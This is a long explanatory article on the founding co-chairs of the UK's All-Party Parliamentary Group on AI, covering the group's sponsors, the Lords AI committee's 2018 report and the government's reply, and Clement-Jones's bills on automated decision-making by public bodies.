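# Lord Clement-Jones and Stephen Metcalfe: the founding co-chairs of the UK's All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence

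## The two founders and their parliamentary group

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, and Stephen Metcalfe, then a Conservative MP, founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) in January 2017. They chaired it together until Metcalfe left Parliament in 2024. Clement-Jones still co-chairs it, now with the Labour MP Allison Gardner. Both within the group and elsewhere, the two men took part in the British debate over how the state should regulate AI and how far public bodies may leave decisions to software. Clement-Jones's views are recorded in many speeches, committee reports and bills, but Metcalfe's are recorded only in scattered sources, so any account of the pair will cover him less fully.

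### Groups, committees and private members' bills

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers who share an interest in a subject or a country. It has "no official status within Parliament", in the words of UK Parliament's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* page. According to the House of Commons Committee on Standards report *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), registration allows a group to call its activities "parliamentary", use a portcullis badge and book rooms on the parliamentary estate. An APPG cannot compel witnesses to appear, and ministers are free to ignore what it publishes. Its reports should carry a notice on the front cover that they are not official publications of either House.

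A select committee is an official committee of one House (sometimes of both). It can send for witnesses and papers, parliamentary clerks staff it, and Parliament expects the government to answer its reports, normally within about two months. People outside Westminster often confuse APPGs with select committees, partly because APPGs also hold "inquiries" and take "evidence". *Work with All-Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs)*, Lancaster University's guide for its researchers, warns that a group's inquiry does "not carry as much weight" as an official one. *All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs)*, in UK Parliament's glossary, says the groups can sometimes be influential, though, because they cross party lines and draw on both Houses.

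A private member's bill is one introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, and few such bills become law. Both founders have had one passed, on subjects unrelated to AI. Clement-Jones's became the Live Music Act 2012, and Metcalfe's became the Powers of Attorney Act 2023, which provided for a digital route to a lasting power of attorney.

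### Two routes to the subject

Clement-Jones, born in 1949, is a lawyer. His entry on Parliament's website, *Lord Clement-Jones*, lists senior legal posts at London Weekend Television, the retail arm of Grand Metropolitan and the retailer Kingfisher, then a long career at the law firm DLA Piper, where he was London managing partner from 2011 to 2016. He chaired the Liberal Party from 1986 until it merged with the Social Democratic Party in 1988, a merger he did much to bring about, and was treasurer of the Liberal Democrats from 2005 to 2010. He became a life peer in 1998 and spoke for his party in the Lords on health, then on culture, media and sport, and later on the creative industries.

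He still held that last brief when the AI group began. The two posts that made his name on the subject came about five months later. According to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page for him, he became Liberal Democrat digital spokesman in the Lords on 9 June 2017 and chair of the Lords AI committee on 29 June. He has been the party's Lords spokesman on science, innovation and technology since February 2023.

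Metcalfe, born in 1966, worked in a family printing business. As a councillor in Epping Forest he held a portfolio that included computing and electronic services. He won South Basildon and East Thurrock in 2010 and joined the Commons Science and Technology Committee that July. Metcalfe wrote on his website that he sat on the committee between 2010 and 2019, but UK Parliament's official *Parliamentary career* page for him shows that he left in March 2015 and returned only on 19 October 2016, as chair. He held the chair until May 2017, served as an ordinary member from September 2017 to November 2019, and rejoined the committee from October 2022 to May 2024.

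The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Select Committee Chairs announced* (2016) reported that the vote for the chair went to four rounds and that Metcalfe had also stood in 2015. By then he was also chairing the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, which is an APPG despite its name and was founded in 1939 to bring scientists and politicians together, so he knew the format well before he helped to start a new group.

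The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee produced its first substantial work on AI, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), during the gap in Metcalfe's membership. It published the report on 12 October, a week before he won the chair, and its members had ordered the text to print a month earlier. Tania Mathias was standing in as chair because Nicola Blackwood had left in July for a ministerial job. Metcalfe is not on the list of members and should not get credit for the report. Two MPs who were on the committee, the Conservative Chris Green and the Scottish National Party's Carol Monaghan, provided some continuity by becoming officers of the AI group the following March.

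The committee had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. When the government could not produce one, the committee opened an inquiry in March 2016, which received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. Its members worried about bias that designers accidentally build into systems, decisions nobody can explain, and the lack of methods for checking that a system works as intended. Their main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would identify principles for the technology, advise the government and encourage public debate. They also criticised ministers for not publishing a digital strategy or setting up the robotics "Leadership Council" promised in March 2015. They did not want general legislation. Mathias said it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" (Think Digital Partners, 2016), though she wanted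 scrutiny of the ethical questions to go ahead.

### The group in its first year

Metcalfe and Clement-Jones set up their group three months after that report. On another page of his website, *Driving Science & Technology*, Metcalfe recalled that they wanted "more focus from Parliamentarians on the opportunities and risks of AI". The Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank under Professor Birgitte Andersen, ran the group from the start as its secretariat, the organisation that handles an APPG's meetings and publications.

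A flyer, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI* (2017), lists the first year's programme, which consisted mainly of ninety-minute evidence meetings in the early evening. The first, on 20 March, was called "What is AI to you?", and the second, a week later, covered moral issues in automated decisions. Later meetings covered "data capitalism", business models and governance, and two in October dealt with inequality, skills and jobs, and with what other countries were doing. The organisers billed the Christmas reception on 6 December as an eighth evidence meeting, on "A Positive Vision of the Future with AI".

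That December the group published APPG AI (2017), a short brochure of its findings. It lists 15 events for the year: seven evidence meetings, four advisory board meetings, two dinners and two receptions, with 1,309 participants in total, based on replies to invitations. It also lists 45 MPs and seven peers, so most participants must have come from outside Parliament, even if the two figures were compiled slightly differently. The group also produced ten publications that year, including a paper by Clement-Jones on growing public awareness of AI and a submission to the Lords AI committee, which he was chairing at the time.

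The findings begin with a single recommendation, to appoint a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office. A year earlier, the Commons committee had proposed a commission that would advise the government from outside. The minister would instead work at the centre of government, coordinating the new bodies it was then creating (an Office for AI, an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation), promoting the use of AI across the country, maintaining public trust in it and protecting British competitiveness. None of the five objectives for the post is regulatory.

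The group proposed a form of regulation under accountability, the last of its six policy areas after data, infrastructure, skills, innovation and trade. It wanted organisations to answer for decisions made by the algorithms they use and to keep standardised records of how those decisions were made. It also wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to set up audits that would act as a watchdog. But it proposed a National Data Charter that would move policy from protecting data towards opening and releasing it. The group seems to have been keen on the technology and to have seen accountability as part of what was needed for the public to trust it.

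It is hard to tell how much of this came from the two chairs. According to the group's brochure for 2026–27, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the co-chairs and other parliamentarians chair the events, while the secretariat delivers the programme, organises the publications and handles "advocacy and outreach" and relations with partners. The 2017 papers fit that pattern, since enquiries went to the Big Innovation Centre, which also held the copyright in the findings. Metcalfe, as the chair from the Commons, was the group's registered contact. It would be unsafe to read the 2017 findings as either man's personal view, except in the paper under Clement-Jones's name.

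A post much like the one the group recommended eventually appeared. In a letter dated 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee congratulated Kanishka Narayan on becoming Minister for AI, with a seat at Cabinet and based partly in the Cabinet Office. The letter came almost nine years after the group's recommendation and does not link the post to it.

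### Who pays, and for what

In its brochure, the group now describes itself as the "only permanent, authoritative voice" in Parliament on all AI matters, which is hard to reconcile with the standard statement on the same page that APPGs are informal. The Commons science committee is permanent and official, and it has held an inquiry into the governance of AI, in which Metcalfe took part. The most charitable reading is that no other body in Parliament has dealt solely with AI for so long, since the Lords AI committee was temporary. But its long existence does not give the group authority, and an APPG speaks only for its own members.

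The slogan matters more because it also appears where the secretariat recruits. On its page for the group, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*, the Big Innovation Centre offers those who join "a unique opportunity to impact" the regulatory landscape, among other things. Associates get invitations before the public and a place in the group's directory. There are also receptions for around 200 "high-level attendees", often on the terrace of the Houses of Parliament.

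Companies and institutions outside Parliament pay the centre to act as secretariat. Their names are in the official register of APPGs, which the website Parallel Parliament republished as *Artificial Intelligence APPG* (2024):

| Year beginning in January | Organisations paying for the secretariat |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
| 2020 | Blue Prism, British Standards Institution, CMS, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto |
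| 2021 and 2022 | British Standards Institution, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| 2023 and 2024 | British Standards Institution, Brunel University London, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |

Deloitte, PwC and the law firm CMS (Olswang before a merger) appear as sponsors throughout. *King's staff and students part of All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, from King's College London, also lists EDF Energy among the first year's supporters. The big AI developers are mostly absent, and Microsoft appears only in 2020. Professional firms that advise other businesses on AI have sponsored the group more consistently. Parallel Parliament's copy of the register gives no amounts, although the rules require groups to register the approximate value of a benefit in bands, so we can't tell from it how much sponsors pay for the secretariat.

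Many of the same organisations have people on the advisory board, which comments on the group's strategy and helps its officers set it. The 2026–27 brochure lists 20 board members. Thirteen come from companies, including Meta, BT, Santander, Capgemini, Deloitte and CMS, and four from universities. The other three represent the British Standards Institution, the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research institute) and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The Big Innovation Centre's own list differs slightly and includes people from six of the seven organisations that paid in 2024. Neither list states whether a seat depends on payment. The Future of Life Institute's membership, at least, makes it difficult to call the board simply an industry lobby.

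Critics of industry-funded APPGs have objected to the system as a whole. In a response printed in the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Responses to consultation on guidance* (2022), the Chartered Institute of Public Relations complained that some secretariats had used groups for commercial gain, and cited one that tried to sell sponsorship. The House of Commons Committee on Standards feared "the next great parliamentary scandal", with companies in effect buying access to politicians. Neither body named the AI group in its criticism. Nothing in the register or in the group's papers shows that a sponsor bought a recommendation, and the Big Innovation Centre states that it has always followed the rules on lobbying and transparency. It also publishes the group's reports.

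The government told the committee that it welcomed more openness about money but did not want a ban on outside secretariats, and that heavy rules might drive some groups off the register. In the Commons, the Conservative MP Tim Loughton similarly said he expected the new rules to deter groups, some of them for no good reason (Hansard, *All-party Parliamentary Groups Debate*, 2023). The committee thought APPGs valuable and found little support in either House for barring outside secretariats. It settled for disclosure, with stricter duties for any group that receives more than £1,500 a year in outside benefits. Such a group must publish an annual report and have an MP from outside the group chair its annual general meeting.

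The rules, which the House approved in July 2023, also cap the number of officers at four. Parallel Parliament's copy of the register shows 15 of the AI group's officers leaving on 13 December 2023, almost certainly because of the cap. Having many vice-chairs from different parties had been one of the group's better grounds for claiming to represent more than its sponsors.

Clement-Jones has a financial interest in the subject. He has been a consultant to the law firm DLA Piper since 2018. When he sat on a Lords committee on electronic trade documents, he described the work as advice "on AI policy and regulation", according to UK Parliament's *Interests declared by members of the Special Public Bill Committee*. He declared the interest again before asking a question in a Lords exchange on AI legislation on 16 July 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Lord Clement-Jones* page. Lords rules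 permit paid outside work if members register it. Two other law firms pay towards the group's secretariat, but DLA Piper does not.

A firm that advises businesses on AI rules has a stake in what those rules are. UK Parliament's *Category 2* guidance on paid employment mostly excuses members from registering the clients of a firm they work for, so an outsider cannot check whether a client has an interest in a given amendment. There is no evidence that a client has ever shaped what he said. A smaller entry in his registered interests is more closely connected to the group. Consolidate's *Lord Clement-Jones*, a copy of those interests, lists under earnings a consultancy with "Big Innovation Centre, India", which ended in May 2021. The entry gives no sum and does not explain how the Indian business relates to the London secretariat.

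Metcalfe lost his seat in the July 2024 general election, finishing third behind the Reform UK candidate James McMurdock. Clement-Jones could not lead the group alone, because the rules allow a peer to be co-chair but require a chair from the Commons. Allison Gardner had replaced Metcalfe by 23 October, when the group issued its brochure for the new Parliament (APPG AI, 2024).

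## The Lords inquiry chaired by Clement-Jones, 2017–2020

The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances ...". Clement-Jones chaired the committee of thirteen peers. Metcalfe, as an MP, had no part in it.

*AI in the UK* (2018), the report of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, describes the committee's work. The committee called for evidence on 19 July 2017 and received 223 written submissions, more than three times as many as the Commons science committee had received for its AI inquiry a year earlier. Between October and December it heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind, Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge and the BBC, and took a lesson in programming a neural network. The committee published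 the report on 16 April 2018.

The report deals almost entirely with "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks. The committee saw "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, and thought the real risks of AI "far more mundane, yet still pressing". This judgement has dated faster than any other in the report. It also affects the committee's main conclusion, because the case for leaving AI to existing regulators depended partly on seeing AI as a set of specialised tools used across many industries.

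### No general AI law "at this stage"

Witnesses held roughly three views on regulation. Some thought existing law was enough, since most AI is part of products and services that safety, liability or data protection rules already cover. Others wanted to move slowly because they feared badly drafted rules would hold back British companies or be out of date by the time Parliament passed them. A third group wanted action at once. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics argued that biased algorithms were already perpetuating injustice, and the law firm Bristows suggested that regulation might help the industry, just as people trust aviation partly because the state regulates it heavily.

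The Lords AI committee decided that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". It was persuaded by Chris Reed, a law professor who thought no single regime could sensibly apply to every AI system, and by Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey, who pointed out that companies could escape an AI law by no longer calling their software AI. The committee also noted that few witnesses had a clear idea of what specific regulation it should consider.

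The committee therefore preferred to leave AI to the regulators of each sector. To make this workable, it asked the new Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to look for gaps in existing regulation. It also asked the National Audit Office to advise on whether regulators, above all the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator), had the resources for the extra work. The committee called the plans for the Centre a "possible blueprint for a regulator" if the country came to need one.

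In the meantime it proposed five ethical principles. According to MIT Technology Review's *UK lawmakers want to bring good old British decorum*, the first four were that AI should serve the common good, that it should be intelligible and fair, that nobody should use it to diminish people's data rights or privacy, and that all citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside it. The fifth was that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

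The committee wanted the Centre to draw up a code of conduct for public bodies and companies in every sector. Organisations would sign up voluntarily, though the code could later become the basis for a law. Few companies would object to principles this general, so the code's effect would depend largely on what it required of them. But the committee had already proposed a strict rule on intelligibility.

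### Decisions without an explanation

A deep learning system passes information through many layers of processing, and even its developers cannot always tell which factors led to a decision. The committee considered two remedies. Technical transparency lets experts inspect how a system works, for instance by reading its source code, but inspection may not reveal why the system reached a particular decision. Explainability means the system can give the information and logic behind its decision. The committee thought explainability more useful to most citizens, though it wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent kinds of AI, even if these were somewhat less accurate.

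The committee said that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. It accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until better methods of explanation existed.

Several witnesses had argued against such a high bar, arguing that human decisions are often impenetrable too and that a ban on techniques nobody fully understands would limit what AI could achieve. A group from the University of Edinburgh proposed licensing critical systems based on standardised tests, whatever mechanism the AI used. The committee reported this idea but did not really answer it. One possible answer is that people can learn little from a good test score about whether the system got their own case right, while an explanation gives them something to challenge.

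The committee also noticed a gap in the Data Protection Bill then before Parliament. The bill's safeguards applied only to significant decisions based "solely on automated processing". Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told the committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated and that software more often supports a human decision, for example in detecting child abuse. He preferred the French Digital Republic Act of 2016, which covers decisions that public bodies take on the basis of an algorithm, even if a person is also involved. The committee said it was concerned but did not recommend changing the bill. Clement-Jones later addressed the problem in his own bills.

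### Data and market power

Many witnesses worried that a few large technology companies, most of them American, were accumulating data that smaller competitors could not match. More data improves a product, which attracts more users, who supply still more data. The Confederation of British Industry disputed the idea of a data monopoly. It argued that one company's use of a dataset does not stop another from using the same data, and that a business which has paid to build and protect a dataset is entitled to a return on it.

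The committee was more worried than the confederation. It urged the government and the Competition and Markets Authority to review how big technology companies used data and whether they were monopolising it. It also wanted public bodies to open more of their data to researchers and small firms, while taking account of its commercial value. The government planned to introduce "data trusts", a framework of agreed rules for sharing data, and the committee said that people whose personal data was shared this way should have some form of representation.

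The parliamentary group had also favoured releasing data in its proposal for a National Data Charter, published four months earlier. The committee paid more attention to who would profit. It feared that hospitals, negotiating one by one with AI developers, would undervalue patient records, and asked for a national framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018.

### The chairman, the committee and the group

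Clement-Jones has said that the committee recommended a "Warnock approach" to AI. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired an official inquiry into in vitro fertilisation in the 1980s. Her report led to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 and, the following year, to a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Her admirers credit her with holding the moral debate while the technology was still developing, so that Parliament could regulate on terms the public accepted.

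*AI in the UK* mentions Warnock in a box about the fertility regulator. Baroness Harding, who had submitted evidence, wrote that Warnock's committee "settled public opinion" and allowed Britain to benefit from the technology. Matt Hancock, then the digital minister, cited the regulator as a good precedent for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Neither passage is a recommendation, and Warnock does not appear in any of the committee's 74 conclusions and recommendations, all of which are reprinted in the government's reply. The committee saw the comparison with the fertility regulator as a reason for caution, and warned ministers against inadvertently turning the Centre into a regulator.

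Clement-Jones's label is fair if he means that the committee wanted the country to agree on ethics first and legislate later if necessary, though it seems to be his own and not the committee's.

On most other points, his views in 2018 are hard to tell from the committee's. In a statement as chairman, quoted in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), he spoke of "a unique opportunity to shape AI positively for the public's benefit", which is close to the report's summary. When he opened the Lords debate on 19 November 2018, he praised his colleagues' "high degree of unanimity" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018)).

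The committee and the parliamentary group shared members besides Clement-Jones, including the Bishop of Oxford and Lord Holmes of Richmond. There is little sign, though, that the group's submission influenced the committee. It named five recent publications that it had "sought to build upon", including the Commons report of 2016, but none of the group's work. Nor did it cite the group in its footnotes on explainability or regulation. Deloitte and PwC, both sponsors of the group, submitted their own evidence to the committee, which cited them by name.

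The two bodies' views were closest on who should be in charge of AI policy. The group wanted a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office. The committee asked only that it be clear who was responsible for AI policy "around the Cabinet table". It could easily have reached that view without the group, since one of its witnesses, Nicola Perrin, had complained about the number of new bodies people were proposing. The committee also declined to recommend a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, which the constitutional scholar Andrew Blick had suggested.

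### What the government accepted and refused

The ministers Sam Gyimah and Margot James replied on 27 June 2018. In their covering letter, Gyimah and James (2018) called the report timely and "well-informed". The answers themselves, in the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), were more mixed:

| What the committee wanted | What the government answered |
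|---|---|
| No general AI law; existing regulators to handle AI in their sectors | Agreed |
| Research funders to make applicants consider how others might misuse their work | Agreed, through existing peer review |
| No high-impact system without a full explanation of its decisions | Resisted |
| A review of data monopolies | No specific review promised; the competition authority was already giving priority to digital markets |
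| The Law Commission to examine liability for harm caused by AI | Would involve the commission "as appropriate" |
| An AI code for all sectors, drawn up with some urgency | Left to the new Centre, pending a consultation on its role |
| Part of a £2.5 billion investment fund reserved for smaller AI firms | Refused; the fund was open to all sectors |
| A definition of autonomous weapons closer to other countries' | Refused |
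| A global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019 | No commitment |
| A yearly progress report to Parliament | No commitment |

The deepest disagreement was over explanations. The government thought too much emphasis on transparency could deter people from using AI and so deny patients part of their care. The health department expected many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, to rely on deep learning. It suggested showing how much weight an algorithm gave each piece of information, or using counterfactuals, which show what would need to be different for the result to change.

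These are explanations of a sort, so the two sides were fairly close on technique. But when an explanation was inadequate, the committee would have held the system back from use, whereas the health department would have used it alongside human experts and relied on patients' informed consent.

The Ministry of Defence said it had "no plans" to change its definition of autonomous weapons, and noted that countries had not yet agreed on one in United Nations talks. Under the ministry's definition, a system was autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". The committee had compared this with the definitions of seven other countries and the Holy See, most of which depend on whether a human controls or supervises the weapon. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had told the committee that the British definition set the bar so high that it was effectively meaningless.

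The UK Government's reply was also weak on funding for existing regulators, which both sides supposedly agreed should oversee AI. That approach works only if the regulators can afford the staff and expertise. The committee had asked for the National Audit Office's advice on this, and the government answered with a £10 million fund to help regulators support new technologies and £9 million for the Centre. Even with this money, it was unclear whether the Information Commissioner could cope with the extra work.

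The government pointed out one apparent confusion by the committee, which had treated the controversy over DeepMind's use of patient data from the Royal Free hospital trust in London as a lesson for AI in the NHS and insisted that it must not be repeated. The government said the app at the centre of the dispute did not use AI, but accepted that the lessons about patient data still applied.

### The follow-up of 2020

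Because the Lords AI committee no longer existed, the House of Lords Liaison Committee checked on progress, using a procedure for revisiting finished inquiries. The procedure began in October 2020, according to UK Parliament's *2020-21 select committee activity reviewed by Liaison Committee*. AI was the first subject the Liaison Committee reported on, as WiredGov's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence* (2020) noted. The committee published its report, *No Room for Complacency*, on 18 December 2020.

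AI had spread in the meantime. Some police forces were using facial recognition, and public bodies had started AI projects in response to Covid-19. The Liaison Committee thought the growth hugely beneficial but saw new risks to personal data, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *House of Lords liaison committee report on AI published*. The committee gave the government some credit for its work since 2018, but found that ministers were still not adequately coordinating AI policy or the use of data and technology by national and local government. The Lords AI committee had asked for this kind of coordination in 2018.

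The Liaison Committee thought the argument over ethical principles had largely ended. It said the government should now move on to "how to instil them" in the systems people were building and using, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). Baker McKenzie's *House of Lords Committee publishes new report* recorded that the committee also wanted active steps to explain to the public how AI uses their personal data. The committee's other requests included training for regulators and retraining for workers, according to the trade association techUK's *AI in the UK*.

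The Liaison Committee did not ask for a general AI law. The law firm CMS, another of the group's sponsors, concluded in *AI in the UK* that separate AI regulation was "not currently an option" in Britain, unlike in the European Union. The committee's request for training suggests that it still expected existing regulators to regulate AI but doubted that they were ready.

The government replied in a letter to Clement-Jones on 22 February 2021. It welcomed the report's "positive reflections", said it took the warning about complacency seriously, and added that its advisers on the AI Council had given it a similar message (UK Government, *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The Lords did not debate the follow-up until 25 May 2022, seventeen months after its publication. Clement-Jones opened the debate in a Grand Committee, a sitting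 held away from the main chamber (Hansard, 2022).

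## Automated decisions by public bodies, 2017–2026

At the end of February 2017, a month after Metcalfe and Clement-Jones founded their group, the Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the use of algorithms in public and business decisions. Metcalfe chaired the committee, but the idea came from Stephanie Mathisen of the campaign group Sense about Science. The committee chose her proposal from more than 70 after inviting the public to suggest subjects. Metcalfe said faster computing raised the question of "how to provide the right safeguards and oversight", according to WiredGov's *Dragons' Den style pitches yield three new inquiries* (2017).

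The general election that spring stopped the inquiry and ended Metcalfe's time as chair. A new committee under the Liberal Democrat Norman Lamb resumed it, with Metcalfe as an ordinary member. The inquiry received 78 written submissions, 47 of them before the election, and heard 21 witnesses, according to UK Parliament. MPs do not sign select committee reports, but the minutes of 15 May 2018, in UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018), list Metcalfe among the nine members present, who agreed all 97 paragraphs without a vote. He therefore shares responsibility for the report, though no part of it is identifiably his.

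In *Algorithms in decision-making*, the committee asked the government to publish a list of the algorithms with significant effects that central government was using or planning to use. It also wanted a ministerial champion to oversee them. Where an algorithm affected people's rights or liberties, the committee wanted departments to publish, by default, an explanation good enough for a reasonable person to challenge the result. A month earlier, the Lords AI committee had proposed a stricter rule that would have kept unexplained systems out of use.

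The committee cited as an example a tool that helped Durham Constabulary officers decide whether a suspect was eligible for deferred prosecution. The tool used 34 predictors, including age, gender and postcode, and was trained on more than 100,000 custody events. An officer still made the decision, so data protection rules on solely automated decisions would not have covered it. The committee worried about a "grey area" in which a human rubber-stamps an algorithm's suggestion. It asked the Information Commissioner and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to report by May 2019 on whether the law needed to change.

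Metcalfe returned to the subject on 1 November 2022, when he chaired a panel on AI and transparency at the UK Internet Governance Forum, a conference on internet policy. The *UK Internet Governance Forum Report 2022* (2022) records that he drew on the parliamentary group's work, asked whether enough people knew how and why others collected their data, and urged greater scrutiny of its misuse. According to his website, Stephen Metcalfe MP, he said of AI, "We have to take control of it". Neither account mentions him asking for a new law. Evert Haasdijk of Deloitte, one of the group's sponsors, made a more specific demand. He wanted governments and companies to be open about their decisions to automate and about what people could do when errors occurred.

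### From a debate to a bill

On 12 February 2020, Clement-Jones opened a short Lords debate on algorithms in the public sector and called for binding rules. He cited a Guardian investigation that had found about 140 of 408 councils using privately developed risk-assessment tools, particularly for benefits. Research by the Data Justice Lab had found 53 of 96 local authorities, and about a quarter of police authorities, using algorithms for prediction or to help with decisions. According to Hansard (2020), he wanted a minister to make sure that public bodies' algorithms met the Nolan principles, the standards of conduct for British public life. He also wanted compulsory bias testing and a register of systems in use.

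Lord Clement-Jones overstated one of his sources. He told peers that the Commons committee had urged the adoption of a legally enforceable right to explanation, but it had only asked for a review to consider such safeguards. His wording is very close to that of a press report, *Government must help citizens challenge algorithm decisions, MPs conclude* (Trendall, 2018), but Trendall wrote that MPs wanted the government to "consider" the idea.

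The minister, Baroness Barran, did not promise legislation and pointed to work at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Baroness Rock, who sat on the centre's board, said it would not recommend new obligations lightly, but cited Canada's work as an example of how public bodies might assess their algorithms. A 2019 Canadian directive requires government bodies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a written assessment of a decision system's risks and benefits.

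Clement-Jones put the same requirement into the Public Authority Algorithm Bill, which he introduced on 29 November 2021. The bill would also have created a "Minister for standards in algorithm use", but it never got past its first reading. On the day he introduced it, the government published what became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for public bodies to describe which algorithmic tools they use and why. The ministerial statement, in Hansard's *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency* (2021), described Britain as one of the first countries to develop such a national standard.

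Use of the template was voluntary, and few bodies filled it in. By March 2024 seven records had been published, none of them from the Home Office or the Department for Work and Pensions, according to *Safe, Responsible and Transparent Automated Decision Making in the Public Sector* (2024), a briefing by the legal organisations JUSTICE and Public Law Project. The briefing supported amendments that Clement-Jones had tabled to the Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill.

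One amendment would have obliged public authorities to "have due regard" to making their automated systems responsible and minimising harm, much as they must already have due regard to equality. It would also have required impact assessments and covered private companies carrying out public functions. Another amendment would have made the ATRS compulsory by law, and there were three alternatives to it. The weakest would have let a minister decline to impose any such duty, provided Parliament received the reasons every six months. The government had just promised to require departments to use the standard, but through guidance rather than legislation. The data protection bill fell when the prime minister called the 2024 general election, and Clement-Jones put many of the same ideas into his own bill.

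Lord Clement-Jones introduced his bill to regulate public sector AI and automation on 9 September 2024. In Computer Weekly's *Lord introduces bill to regulate public sector AI and automation*, he argued that Britain could not risk another Horizon scandal. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters using evidence from Horizon, its faulty accounting software. The case shows how hard it can be to challenge computer evidence, but the bill might not have covered it, because the bill deals with administrative decisions about "service users" and the sub-postmasters were running the branches.

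The evidence he gave at second reading on 13 December was closer to the bill's purpose. According to Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2024), much of it came from the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch. The group had reported that councils' algorithms secretly gave 540,000 benefit applicants a fraud-risk score, and that commercial algorithms processed the data of 1.6 million people in social housing to predict who would not pay their rent. Other tools used data on more than 250,000 people to predict abuse, homelessness or unemployment. These are the campaign group's figures for how many people the tools assessed, and they do not show how many were harmed. More damagingly, the group also found that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud and error.

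Clement-Jones also recalled the summer of 2020, when an algorithm estimated A-level and GCSE grades after the pandemic stopped the exams. He said pupils from poorer areas in particular had unfairly missed out on university places. That August the Home Office agreed to stop using a tool that sorted visa applications, after the digital rights campaign group Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants brought a legal challenge. Clement-Jones described the tool as a "speedy boarding lane for white people" from favoured countries. The Home Office dropped it before a court could rule on the accusation.

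### A benefit claim under the 2024 bill

Suppose a council wants to buy software that scores housing benefit claimants on their risk of fraud. Claims with high scores go to an officer, who may suspend payment.

Clause 2 of the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill covers any tool or statistical model that a public authority uses "to inform, recommend or make" a decision about a service user. The software therefore falls within the bill even though an officer makes the final decision. The clause exempts national security systems and software that only automates a calculation people could do by hand and fully understand. A program that calculates benefit from rent and income would probably be exempt. The bill also seems to exclude any scoring tool the council already had, because it applies only to systems that authorities develop or procure from six months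 after it passes. Many of the tools Big Brother Watch had found would have stayed outside the law until councils replaced them.

Under clause 3, the council would have to complete an impact assessment before deploying the new software. The assessment would weigh the benefits against the risks and explain how the council had reduced those risks. Independent reviewers would examine the software's accuracy, and a compulsory bias assessment would check, for instance, whether it unfairly singled out disabled claimants. The council would then have 30 days to publish the results. Clause 4 would require a separate transparency record giving the reasons for using the software, its technical details and the arrangements for human oversight.

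Clause 5 would require a notice on a public register, by the time the council started using the tool, saying that software played a part in these decisions. The council would have to give a claimant whose payments stopped a "meaningful and personalised explanation". She might learn that her score had risen because her declared earnings did not match another record, and be able to show that the record was out of date. The council would also have to monitor results, check its data and audit the system regularly.

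Under clause 6, the officer must have the authority and competence to challenge the score, and training in how the system works. The system would also keep logs under clause 7, normally for at least five years, recording whether each final decision followed its recommendation. These logs would show whether officers almost always followed the score, the rubber-stamping that had worried the Commons committee in 2018.

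The supplier might refuse to let the council examine the software, citing its contract or intellectual property. If that prevented effective assessment or monitoring, clause 8 would forbid the council to use the software. Clause 9 would require the government to ensure the claimant could take her case to an independent dispute resolution service. The bill does not specify who would run this service or whether its rulings would bind the council. It also names no regulator and sets no penalties, which would have left enforcement largely to the courts.

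### Objections in the Lords

Viscount Camrose, who had been the minister for AI until the election, replied for the Conservatives. He supported the bill's aims but misread clause 3(3) as requiring a new assessment for every system update, which he thought impractical because systems often change daily. The clause requires the assessment to be updated only when a system's functionality or scope changes, which is close to the limit to "significant changes" he wanted. What counts as such a change is somewhat arguable, because the bill does not define functionality, and retraining a fraud model could change whom it flags without changing its purpose. The Earl of Effingham nevertheless repeated the objection for the Conservatives eight weeks later.

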